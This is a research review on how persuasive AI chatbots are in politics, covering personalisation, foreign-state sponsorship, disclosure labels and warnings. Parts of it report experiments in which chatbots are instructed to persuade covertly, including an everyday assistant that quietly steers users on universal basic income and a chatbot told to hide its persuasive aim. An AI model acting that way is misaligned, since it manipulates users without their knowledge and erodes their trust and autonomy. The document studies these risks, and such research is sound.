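The fairest test of what dialogue adds is to compare it with a one-way message in the same experiment, with similar participants and the same questions. Three teams have done this with chatbots, and their results differ.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared conversation with a chatbot to a 200-word persuasive text. Conversation was 41% more effective with GPT-4o and 52% more effective with GPT-4.5, a gain of about three points in each case. This implies that the text moved people by about seven points and the conversation by about ten. The text, which took perhaps a minute to read, therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation.

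In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that messages that engaged people in an exchange were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues note that their result contrasts sharply with those of recent smaller studies. The choice of issues may explain part of the disagreement, since Argyle and colleagues chose controversial American ones.

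Video is closer to what state broadcasters produce. Chen, Kalla and colleagues assigned 5,267 Americans to a chatbot, a 30-to-60-second campaign advertisement, or a control group. The issues were immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than the advertisement. When Chen, Kalla and Le repeated the comparison in August 2025 with newer models, the chatbots did better. On tuition for illegal immigrants, a video of a human advocate raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

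The researchers had planned a second comparison on the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video. They substituted the result from the earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples, which gave 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots. This evidence is weaker than the immigration result because it depends on the adjustment.

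Chen, Kalla and Le credit the improvement to better models. But the typical chatbot also wrote more, averaging 614 words per conversation in the later experiment, up from 281 in the earlier one. If the volume of information persuades people, longer conversations would explain some of the gain.

In all these comparisons, the chatbot conversation takes several minutes and contains many arguments, while the competing message takes a minute or less. To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers would have to compare a conversation with a text or video of the same length and with the same number of claims. On present evidence, when a conversation is more persuasive than a short message, it is roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive. That advantage would probably be smaller against a half-hour documentary.

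### Chatbots beside state video

No experiment has compared a chatbot with a state broadcaster's programmes. The closest comparison uses studies that measured how many more people agreed with a message after receiving it.

| What people received | Participants | Rise in the share taking its side |
|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese state videos (Mattingly and colleagues) | 19 countries | 38 points |
| An article from a covert Russian or Iranian campaign (Goldstein and colleagues) | Americans | 23 points |
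| A conversation with a chatbot about tuition for immigrants (Chen and colleagues) | Americans | 20 points |
| The same argument as an article by GPT-3 instead of the covert campaign (Goldstein and colleagues) | Americans | 19 points |
| A human advocate's video about tuition for immigrants (Chen and colleagues) | Americans | 14 points |

The state videos moved opinion more than the chatbots did, but the questions were so different that this doesn't mean the videos are more persuasive. The videos dealt with China's political system, which many participants knew little about, whereas the chatbots discussed immigration, which Americans have been arguing about for decades. A chatbot that argued for China's system might well do better than the videos.

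The table does show that large effects are easy to get when researchers provide the audience. Under forced exposure, both CGTN and a handful of clumsy articles that only 39% of readers found trustworthy looked powerful. Yet few people picked CGTN's videos when they had a choice. A 20-point effect from a chatbot in a paid survey is the same kind of evidence. It shows what would happen if people had the conversation, but persuading people who were already listening was never the main obstacle for broadcasters. Opinions barely moved when Velez and colleagues let people use an assistant as they pleased.

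Backlash was the other obstacle, and on this point the chatbot experiments are more encouraging for would-be persuaders. Russian television and The China Times hardened some of their opponents, whereas chatbots moved opponents more than they moved other people, even in presidential elections, where loyalties are strong. In the contest with human experts, 48% of people who initially opposed the AI system's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of opponents who spoke to a human. Opponents moved more partly because they had more room to move. All of this evidence comes from domestic politics, where even a supporter of the other party is a fellow citizen, so it doesn't show whether people would listen as patiently to an argument on behalf of a government they fear.

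### The publics that researchers have not tested

Almost all the evidence comes from Britain and the United States, though Lin and colleagues also studied Canada and Poland. The Polish result shows that the effect isn't confined to English speakers. But all four countries are rich democracies with plenty of competing news, and the participants were mostly people who take online surveys for money. The evidence doesn't cover the countries where foreign broadcasters have had their largest audiences, such as those with little press freedom.

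It is hard to guess whether the British results overstate or understate the effect elsewhere. Foreign media have often had more influence where people had few other sources, so a chatbot might be more persuasive in such places than in Britain. But people living under censorship may be warier of discussing politics with a machine that records the conversation, and they have more practice at recognising propaganda.

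Each study involving foreign states has tested only part of the problem. Goldstein et al. and Wack et al. used real messages from foreign campaigns, but participants read them as articles. Liu et al. tested a conversation and a foreign label on 403 Americans, but the chatbot did not argue for anything China wanted. No published experiment appears to have used a chatbot to put a foreign government's case to the public that government was trying to reach, or to have tested a chatbot in a poor country or under an authoritarian government.

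Researchers could run such an experiment in one of the countries from the Chinese video study, such as Kenya. They could assign people to talk with a chatbot that argues for China's political system, to watch CGTN's videos on the same subject, or to do neither. A fourth group could choose between the chatbot, the videos and something entertaining. Everyone could answer the same questions again six months later.

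## Whether personalisation adds to the effect

Personalisation can mean three things. A chatbot can respond to what someone says during the conversation, tailor its arguments to personal data it already holds, such as the person's age or party, or speak the person's language and refer to places and events they know. Researchers have tested personal data many times and mostly found that it adds little. They have done far less work on language, which may be more useful to a foreign government.

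### Responding to what people say

A chatbot can adapt to someone without having data on them beforehand, by reading and answering their objections. Conversation was clearly more persuasive than a short text in the largest experiment, but researchers have had difficulty finding any gain in smaller ones.

Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024 with about 3,700 Americans, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 gave some people a generic message and others a message tailored to their answers at the start of the survey. It argued with a third group over six turns, and held a "motivational interview" with a fourth, asking questions that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change position. All four approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly more effective than the others, although the experiments were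 large enough to detect a difference of two points. The researchers had expected the interview to work best and the generic message worst.

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) compared conversation with reading in an experiment conducted entirely in Hebrew. The 200 participants answered five questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax fatty food. They changed 19.2% of their answers after discussing the questions on Telegram with a GPT-4 chatbot that imitated their writing style, and 18.4% after reading paragraphs GPT-4 had written. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

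### Tailoring to personal data

Microtargeting means using data about individuals or small groups to decide what to say to them. The best-known evidence that chatbots do this well is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

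When GPT-4 had personal data about the people it debated, the odds that they would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human without that data. When GPT-4 and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Human debaters were no more persuasive with the same data, and GPT-4 without it was not clearly more persuasive than a human.

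To measure what the data added, however, we have to compare GPT-4 with and without it. The original paper reported a significant difference, but in September 2026 the team published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 49%, with a plausible range from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. The researchers now say this comparison alone can't establish that personalisation helped.

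Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested written messages instead of debates. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four political issues, some of them tailored using up to nine facts about the reader. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and the generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Using nine facts worked no better than using one.

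Two of the issues were sanctions on China and support for NATO, which are close to what a foreign government might want to discuss. On both, the tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic ones, moving opinion by 7.3 points against 11.9 on China and 5.6 against 8.4 on NATO. Messages tailored to the wrong traits moved opinion on NATO by only one point. A government with poor data about foreigners might therefore do better not to tailor its messages.

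Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues then tested personalisation in conversations in three ways. They gave the model each person's initial opinion and written reasons for it, trained the model on conversations that included this information and nine facts about the person, such as age and party, and used a second model with the same information to pick the most persuasive replies. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point.

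*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a similar case in the election experiments by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues. The chatbots in the first three experiments all tailored their answers to people's stated preferences, and when the team analysed the conversations afterwards, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment they added a group whose chatbot did not personalise, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

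### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment used as a baseline. Salvi and colleagues' 81% compares a model that had personal data with a person who didn't, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had over people without the data. The debate format also matters, because arguing for a side tended to harden people's views, and GPT-4 with personal data was the only opponent that avoided this. The researchers had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not give the large amount of information that helped chatbots persuade people in other studies. Choosing the right argument may matter more when the model can make only one.

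In a longer conversation, people soon explain what they think and why. An ordinary chatbot then has much of the information that researchers give a personalised one in advance. This probably explains why Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found so little gain from personalisation, though they did not test this.

The kind of data matters too. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) showed video advertisements about an immigration bill and universal basic income to more than 23,000 people to learn which ones worked on whom, then used the results to choose advertisements for over 5,000 others. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, choosing by a single trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the advertisement that worked best overall. Adding more traits didn't help, and the benefit varied a lot between the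 two issues.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues knew how different groups had responded, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts relied on GPT-4 to guess what would appeal to each group. Hackenburg and Margetts suspect that GPT-4 misjudged some groups or wrote to a stereotype, though the best arguments may also appeal to most people. Rand, who worked on the advertising study, points out that a company selling goods online can see who bought them, while political campaigns rarely get such clear feedback. A government trying to influence people in another country would usually get even less.

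Some studies matched messages to personality instead of age or party. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes work by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT's messages were generally more persuasive when they fitted people's psychological profiles, even if people knew that an AI had written them. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found small gains from political advertisements matched to personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports later studies in which pop-up warnings did not remove the gain.

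However, Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive they found the advertisements, and it is easier to raise those ratings than to change people's opinions. The review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) found three studies that had measured the effect of targeted AI messages on attitudes, and none showed a significant advantage over untargeted messages. Hackenburg and Margetts still expect some future experiments to find an advantage. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they say that their own result does not rule out that AI can make personalised persuasion work better.

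Knowing what people believe about a subject may help a chatbot persuade them more than knowing who they are. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek. The chatbot was not significantly more persuasive when it knew only people's demographics or only how risky they thought the food was. Knowing both added about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. This gain came mainly from people who already saw less risk in the food. Personalisation had no measurable effect on the more worried group, whom a persuader would most want to reach.

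Personalisation can also backfire if it is too obvious. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to decide on a budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. An assistant then argued against the experts' advice, using the same arguments with everyone. Some versions announced that they would explain the matter "based on your background" and drew analogies from the person's job or hobbies. These were less persuasive than a plain version, as were versions that used a warm tone with praise and emojis. Versions that combined the two approaches were about as persuasive as the plain one. Few designers would make personalisation this obvious, so a subtler system might avoid the problem.

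### Assistants that remember their users

Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes, but people may use a real assistant for years. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), lasted five days. Its 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's had no information about them.

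People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and rated it more competent and useful. Personalisation did not speed this up. By the end, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. They also became more willing to follow its advice. Those with a personalised chatbot were less willing at first, but the gap narrowed during the week. The chatbot's familiarity may have seemed intrusive, though this is uncertain because the chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on during the first day.

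Memory may have had effects that people did not notice. Judging by the conversation logs, people's disclosure of personal information grew faster when the chatbot remembered them, though they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. They also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions in a final task, but this result was exploratory and needs repeating. An assistant that gets people to reveal more could build the kind of profile that a foreign government would struggle to buy.

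None of this was political, and the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone. If the results carry over to political persuasion, a state would gain more from having people use its assistant every day than from knowing their personalities. But familiarity may not be enough. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who had the most conversations where universal basic income could come up changed their views no more than those who had the fewest.

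Personalisation could still help by keeping people interested. Akbulut and colleagues cite two studies led by Hannah Kirk. In one, giving a chatbot memory made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, but didn't make it more appealing. In the other, published in 2026, people preferred answers from models trained on their own preferences. Xi and colleagues' participants also enjoyed the personalised conversations slightly more. A state's chatbot might therefore keep more users, even if each conversation were no more persuasive, but nobody has tested this with a political chatbot.

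### Language and local references

Language matters in a more basic way than personality, since an argument has no effect on someone who can't understand it. Chatbots seem able to persuade in several languages. Opinions changed in the Hebrew and Chinese experiments, but neither included a group that received no persuasion. Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment is stronger evidence.

No experiment appears to have compared the same chatbot in people's first language and in a foreign one, or with and without local references. The closest is *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a study of 1,100 people in ten countries, mostly in their own languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. Making a chatbot seem more human affected engagement and trust differently from country to country. The study didn't test persuasion, but it suggests a style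 that persuades people in one country may fail in another. The researchers planned to include China but couldn't access the AI model there. A foreign state's chatbot could face the same problem, much as jamming kept out foreign radio.

The argument that language gives conversational AI an advantage is based on cost. A broadcaster that adds a language must hire journalists and presenters and arrange distribution, so language services are an obvious target for cuts. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* notes that a single model can hold conversations in dozens of languages. The operator doesn't need a separate staff for each, so a government could afford to address groups too small to justify a radio service.

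If a chatbot moves opinion by 9.4 points, the British average, and personal data adds 0.4, personalisation increases its total effect by roughly 4%. Adding a language that doubles the number of users would increase it by 100%, assuming the new users respond in the same way, which no experiment has shown.

There are also reasons to expect less from personalisation. Models tend to be weaker in languages with little written material online, which are often the ones broadcasters drop first. A ministry without speakers of a language can't easily check what its chatbot says in it. Chatbots could also get local references wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) argues that AI systems could analyse vast cultural databases to find the most persuasive approach for each group, but presents this as a concern, not an experimental result. Hackenburg and Margetts cite an evaluation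 of nine earlier models, none of which accurately reflected the political opinions of 22 demographic groups in the United States. Models may understand people in less documented countries even less well.

A model also cannot replace the local reporting of a station such as Radio Free Europe. A chatbot can discuss a local protest in fluent Uzbek only if someone has reported on it. A government that replaces its language services with a chatbot may therefore lose the reporting that would have given people a reason to use the chatbot. Fluency could give the chatbot an advantage over the state's old radio station, but it would not distinguish it from the commercial assistants people already have, which speak many of the same languages.

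## Whether people discount a foreign speaker

In experiments, naming a foreign source has seldom made a message less persuasive by itself. Warnings that a chatbot is slanted or is trying to change people's minds have reduced persuasion more, cutting the chatbot's effect by between a quarter and a half. However well a chatbot speaks their language, people may still not be persuaded if they know a foreign government runs it. International broadcasters have always faced this suspicion, and social media companies have tried to make use of it by labelling posts from state outlets.

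### Labels on articles and posts

*Demonizing the enemy* (Fisher, 2020) reports an experiment from October 2016 in which Americans read an RT article about human rights violations in Ukraine. The experiment varied whether readers knew that RT was Russian-funded and whether they knew its aims. The article worsened opinions of Ukraine whether or not people knew the source. Knowing RT's aims seemed to protect readers who followed politics closely but to strengthen the article's effect on people who knew little about Ukraine.

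The source may matter less when a message consists of factual claims about a third country. A reader can distrust RT and still think the abuses happened, especially if they have heard nothing else about the subject. Most Americans had no strong views on Ukraine in 2016, so they had little to weigh against the article's claims.

Labels have had clearer effects on what people do with a post. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, showed more than 1,500 Facebook users real memes from Russia's 2016 campaign. According to RAND's *Russian Propaganda Hits Its Mark* (2020), people were less likely to "like" a post once they learned it was part of a foreign campaign. RAND also tested a media literacy message lasting less than two minutes, which made strongly partisan users between 8% and 17% less likely to "like" a Russian meme. That figure comes from IREX, the non-profit that supplied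 the message and so had an interest in its success. A "like" is also public, so someone who agrees with a meme might still not want to endorse it once they know it is Russian.

The best test of belief used a real platform's design. In 2022 Twitter, now X, put the words "state-affiliated media" in small grey type under the names of accounts such as Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, Betzer, Booth, Cappio and colleagues (2025) copied these tags in an experiment with 2,555 Americans. Everyone rated the accuracy of 16 tweets. Six appeared to come from Global Times, and three of those were false. One group saw tags naming China, another saw tags naming Serbia, and a third saw tags that named no country. A fourth saw a blue fact-check label under the false tweets, and a fifth saw no labels.

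Tags naming a country had no measurable effect on how accurate people found false Global Times tweets. On a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate), people who saw no labels rated the tweets 1.92 on average, and people who saw the tags rated them between 1.92 and 1.99. It made no difference whether the tag named China, which few participants liked, or Serbia, which Americans tend to see neutrally. Fact-checks lowered the average to 1.73.

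The most likely reason is that few people noticed the tags. Between 15% and 31% of those shown a tag correctly reported seeing it afterwards, compared with 52% for the fact-check, although 84% of all participants could pick out a tweet they had seen. In earlier experiments with more conspicuous warnings, people believed false claims less. Arnold and colleagues used a red alert symbol, for example, and Nassetta and Gross found that labels on RT's YouTube videos worked best when placed over the picture instead of below it.

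Some people also take the tags as a sign of credibility. A third of Betzer and colleagues' participants reported at least moderate trust in state media, and the Chinese and Serbian tags made false tweets seem slightly more accurate to that group. Betzer and colleagues also cite an unpublished study by Tao and Horiuchi, in which tags made posts more believable when the state media came from democracies but had no effect when it came from authoritarian countries. A source label may therefore be an advantage for a state with a good reputation, which would give the BBC good reason to put its name on a chatbot.

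Labels may do more to limit an outlet's audience than to protect its readers. Liang and colleagues found that users appeared to share Chinese state media less after Twitter introduced its labels in 2020. Engagement with state outlets seems to have risen after Twitter dropped the labels in April 2023. Twitter also changed how widely it recommended such accounts around both dates, so the labels may not fully explain either change.

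### A chatbot with a Chinese name

The closest test of a foreign chatbot is an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who recruited Americans in April 2026 to try out a supposedly new model. Half read that it was "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, and half that it was "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. The descriptions were otherwise the same, presenting the model as a leading example of its country's innovation, useful for education, customer service and creative writing. Both groups were actually reading about GPT-4o.

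People then discussed with the chatbot either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid. The chatbot argued against each person's initial position for three rounds. On a 100-point scale, where higher scores meant closer agreement with the chatbot's side, the average answer rose from 25.4 to 35.8, a shift of 0.59 standard deviations. The shift did not differ detectably between the two names or the two topics.

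Labeling the model "Chinese" lowered people's trust in its intentions by 0.26 standard deviations before the conversation, but their final answers did not reflect this distrust.

Liu and colleagues also checked participants' 1,209 messages for resistance that the final ratings could have missed. An AI model that was not given the label each person had seen rated how far each message agreed with the chatbot's side and counted concessions and counter-arguments. People conceded points about three times as often in the later rounds as in the first, and equally with both chatbots. Only six of the 666 messages to the "Chinese" chatbot disparaged it or its origin, as did four of the 543 to the "American" one.

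One result hints that the label mattered to some people. Among those who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" chatbot, people who had thought it had better intentions moved less towards its side, while people who had thought it more competent moved further. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who think of a chatbot as sincere begin to see it as a representative of China, whereas people who think of it as a tool simply consider its arguments. They offer this only as an idea for later research, and the result comes from an unplanned analysis of about a hundred people.

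The experiment is weaker evidence about state chatbots than its main result suggests. Neither topic concerned China, and the label named a company rather than a government. The company also appeared to be selling a general-purpose assistant.

The experiment's size also limits what it can rule out, because the researchers designed it to detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, about five points on their scale and nearly half of the whole effect. A label that made the chatbot a quarter less persuasive would have reduced the effect by only two or three points, which the experiment could easily have missed. The result from the messages is firmer. People's stated positions, as rated by the AI model, moved by almost exactly the same amount with both chatbots, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 0.20 standard deviations.

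Liu and colleagues dropped 40 people who could not remember the model's name or nationality afterwards. This should have made an effect easier to find, since everyone who remained had taken in the label, but the two groups may no longer have been fully comparable. The American group ended up with 181 people and the Chinese group with 222, which may be chance or may mean that the Chinese name was easier to remember.

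The experiment also had no group that held a neutral conversation. Some people's first answers would have been more extreme than their usual view, and their later answers would have moved back without any argument. The chatbot's effect was therefore probably smaller than the ten-point shift. This affects both labels equally, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

### Warnings about slant and motives

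People discount a chatbot when they have reason to think it is biased against them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to persuade them of the view held by most academic economists without inventing evidence.

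Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of material from the other political side and that its answers might therefore favour that side. Others read the same warning plus details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans). All the information was true. A third group read an even-handed notice that AI systems may show some bias despite their developers' efforts, and a fourth read nothing.

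Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger partisan warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (plausible range 16% to 40%). With the milder one, it fell by 23% less. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up their misconception altogether, compared with 22% with the stronger warning. The even-handed notice had no effect. The partisan warnings worked about as well on Democrats as on Republicans.

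The stronger warning led people to write longer messages and dispute more of what ChatGPT told them, but they were no more dismissive than people who had read no warning. In the simplest version of source discounting, listeners instead stop paying attention once they know who is speaking.

However, the warnings also helped people keep mistaken beliefs, because ChatGPT was arguing for the better-supported view. They slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots in general and made people less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. A government could use similar warnings against an honest foreign chatbot. The Soviet Union spent heavily on jamming Western stations, but a censor today might only need to convince people that the chatbot is hostile to them.

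A warning can reduce persuasion without naming a side. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants, in about 60 words, that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they can have motives beyond providing information, and that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate". Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%.

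The first experiment covered housing policy and the second covered 15 contested subjects, from the minimum wage to military support for Israel. In the second, some people also learned exactly which answer the chatbot would argue for, but this had no measurable effect beyond that of the general warning. The warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points on housing and a little over 3 points on the other subjects, on 100-point scales. In absolute terms these reductions were modest, because the chatbots had not moved people very far to begin with. Trust in AI overall did not fall significantly in either experiment, unlike in DiGiuseppe and Robison's.

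Longer training can work too, though it isn't clear why. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people spent about 15 minutes role-playing a language model in training. Afterwards they were harder for AI to persuade, and they rated their own AI literacy higher. But those with the highest ratings weren't the ones who resisted best, and trust in AI had not changed. The exercise may have made people more alert to persuasion, which a literacy scale doesn't measure.

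### Why a country's name does less than a warning

A label can fail because nobody notices it, as Twitter's apparently did, or because it doesn't tell people anything useful. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) shows the second problem. In July 2026 the researchers had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies and was given the most persuasive instructions from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent card with the European Union's "AI generated" badge, then a banner that stayed on the screen throughout the conversation. A third saw the same badge, a statement that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and conceal this aim, and the text of those instructions.

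The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 points with the badge. Almost everyone (97.8%) remembered the badge, so inattention can't explain why it didn't reduce the shift. At least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no badge, knew they were talking to an AI. The statement of intent cut the shift to 6.3 points. The estimated reduction appeared on all 60 policies and was similar for the half on which people were easier to persuade (7.6 points) and the other half (6.2 points).

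Taken together, the chatbot experiments show a fairly consistent pattern.

| What the notice told people | Study | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company, not an American one, made this chatbot | Liu and colleagues | No detectable difference |
| You are talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None |
| AI systems may have some bias despite efforts to correct it | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None |
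| This chatbot may lean towards the party you oppose | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Down 23% to 28% |
| Chatbots can have motives and can be prompted to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | Down about 46% |
| This chatbot has instructions to change your opinion | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Down about half |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different models, issues and scales. None had a comparison group that held a neutral conversation, so their results all include some change that would have happened anyway. A warning can't prevent that change, so the true reductions are probably somewhat larger than the table shows.

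The notices that worked gave people a reason to doubt the arguments. The psychological theory of "persuasion knowledge" holds that people resist more once they recognise that someone is trying to influence them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found signs of this. People who read the statement of intent were more aware of the attempt to persuade them, looked harder for flaws in the arguments and thought the chatbot more manipulative, although they were not significantly angrier.

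A country-of-origin label tells people who built the chatbot but not whether the builder wants something from them. On surveillance or social media, people had little motive to infer. Most Americans could probably guess what a Chinese builder would want them to think about Taiwan, and the label might then work like a partisan warning. The partisan warnings worked without accusing ChatGPT of trying to manipulate anyone. They described a slant that its developers might not have intended, and people discounted ChatGPT because that slant ran against their own views.

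Liu and colleagues suggest another explanation for the contrast with DiGiuseppe and Robison, that many Americans may feel less hostile towards China than towards the opposing party. A Chinese label could seem harmless because people don't dislike China enough, or because they see no connection between China and the topic. Existing experiments can't separate these two explanations.

Fisher's result is harder to fit into the pattern, because learning about RT's intentions did not, on average, make people resist its article. One possible reason is that people need to know something about a subject to resist an argument about it. The participants in the chatbot experiments had heard both sides of the argument about housing or the minimum wage for years, while most of Fisher's readers knew little about Ukraine. If so, warnings would work least well on the subjects where foreign broadcasts have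 been most persuasive, such as how well China's government works. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that their warnings worked better on people who said they knew more about the topic, which counts against this explanation, at least for familiar domestic issues.

Even with the most explicit notice, the chatbot still had half its effect. The remaining 6.3 points is close to the effect of a 200-word text in British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had chosen policies on which people were relatively easy to persuade. An openly identified persuader may therefore lose much of the advantage that conversation has over an ordinary written argument.

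Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented their chatbot as working for a campaign that promoted the policy. People who read this statement of intent found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it, so the disclosure damaged the sponsor as well as the message. The "AI generated" badge did no such harm. Governments that broadcast to improve their image could therefore damage it by putting their names on a chatbot, even if they gained a few points of support for a policy.

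### The experiment that would settle it

The missing test is a chatbot that people know to be speaking for a foreign government about something that government wants. An American version could have the chatbot argue that the United States should stop selling weapons to Taiwan. All participants would talk to the same model with the same instructions, and only the notice on the screen would change:

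- no notice;
- a notice that a Chinese company made the chatbot;
- a notice that the chatbot speaks for the Chinese government;
- a notice that the chatbot speaks for the Chinese government and has instructions to change the participant's opinion.

Another group would have a neutral conversation, to show how much opinion changes without persuasion. Other participants would go through the same conditions on a subject in which Beijing has no stake, such as school uniforms. The researchers should keep people who forget the notice in the analysis, because many people outside an experiment would forget it too.

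Researchers would need roughly 580 people per group, rather than the 200 or so Liu and colleagues had, for the usual 80% chance of detecting a 28% cut in an effect like the one they measured. Showing that the label matters more for Taiwan than for school uniforms would take several times as many people, because it means comparing two differences.

Each explanation predicts a different result. If people treat chatbots as tools whoever makes them, the company label will have no effect, even on Taiwan. If they need only a hint about motive, naming the government will work about as well as spelling out its instructions. Opinion might also move away from Beijing's position, as it did among Beijing's critics who read The China Times. State media videos on TikTok similarly worsened some Americans' opinions of China. None of the warnings in the chatbot experiments produced that reaction on average,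 but none of those chatbots represented a rival state.

The results would probably vary between countries. In Kenya or Indonesia, where fewer people may regard China as a threat, naming the Chinese government might do no harm or even help, as tags from democracies seemed to help posts in Tao and Horiuchi's study. The experiment should therefore include at least one country where the sponsor is popular and one where it isn't. It should also test democracies as sponsors, since Pakistanis might distrust a chatbot that speaks for the American government as much as Americans would distrust one that speaks for the Chinese government.

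One more group should see the notice first and then decide whether to talk to the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, so they couldn't tell how many people would have left, and other researchers arranged the conversations in advance too. If a government's name mainly stops people from starting a conversation, experiments that pay everyone to have one will miss most of the name's effect.

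## How often persuasive conversations happen outside experiments

Velez and colleagues measured how often an assistant gets the chance to persuade in ordinary use. They built one that people could use for whatever they liked, told it to argue a case when the subject came up, and counted how often it did. Other researchers and companies have published figures on what people ask chatbots and on the cost of getting someone to talk to one. Together, these findings give rough numbers for two terms in the formula for the effect on a population, the share of people reached and the share of those people who receive the persuasive message.

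### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

In June and July 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them enrolled. The assistant worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, file uploads and voice. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless a person switched to Claude Sonnet 5, and it could import people's preferences from the assistant they normally used. For the first four weeks participants earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. During those weeks their average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

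In August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant began arguing against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another 1,106 kept an ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept an ordinary assistant, but had one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income with a chatbot in the final survey. Everyone could earn four dollars a week by having at least ten conversations about anything.

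The researchers chose universal basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it is connected with jobs and money, which people often discuss with assistants. They refined the assistant's instructions using participants' earlier messages, so that it would bring up the policy often without sounding forced. They expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the policy, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested questions about the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had encountered the policy. Without the changes, reaching that many people would have taken about 11 more weeks. The assistant raised universal basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

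| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the assistant's side | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support on a yes-or-no item | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |
| Feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | up 0.13 SD | up 1.55 SD |
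| Feeling that the chatbot was biased | up 0.12 SD | up 1.28 SD |

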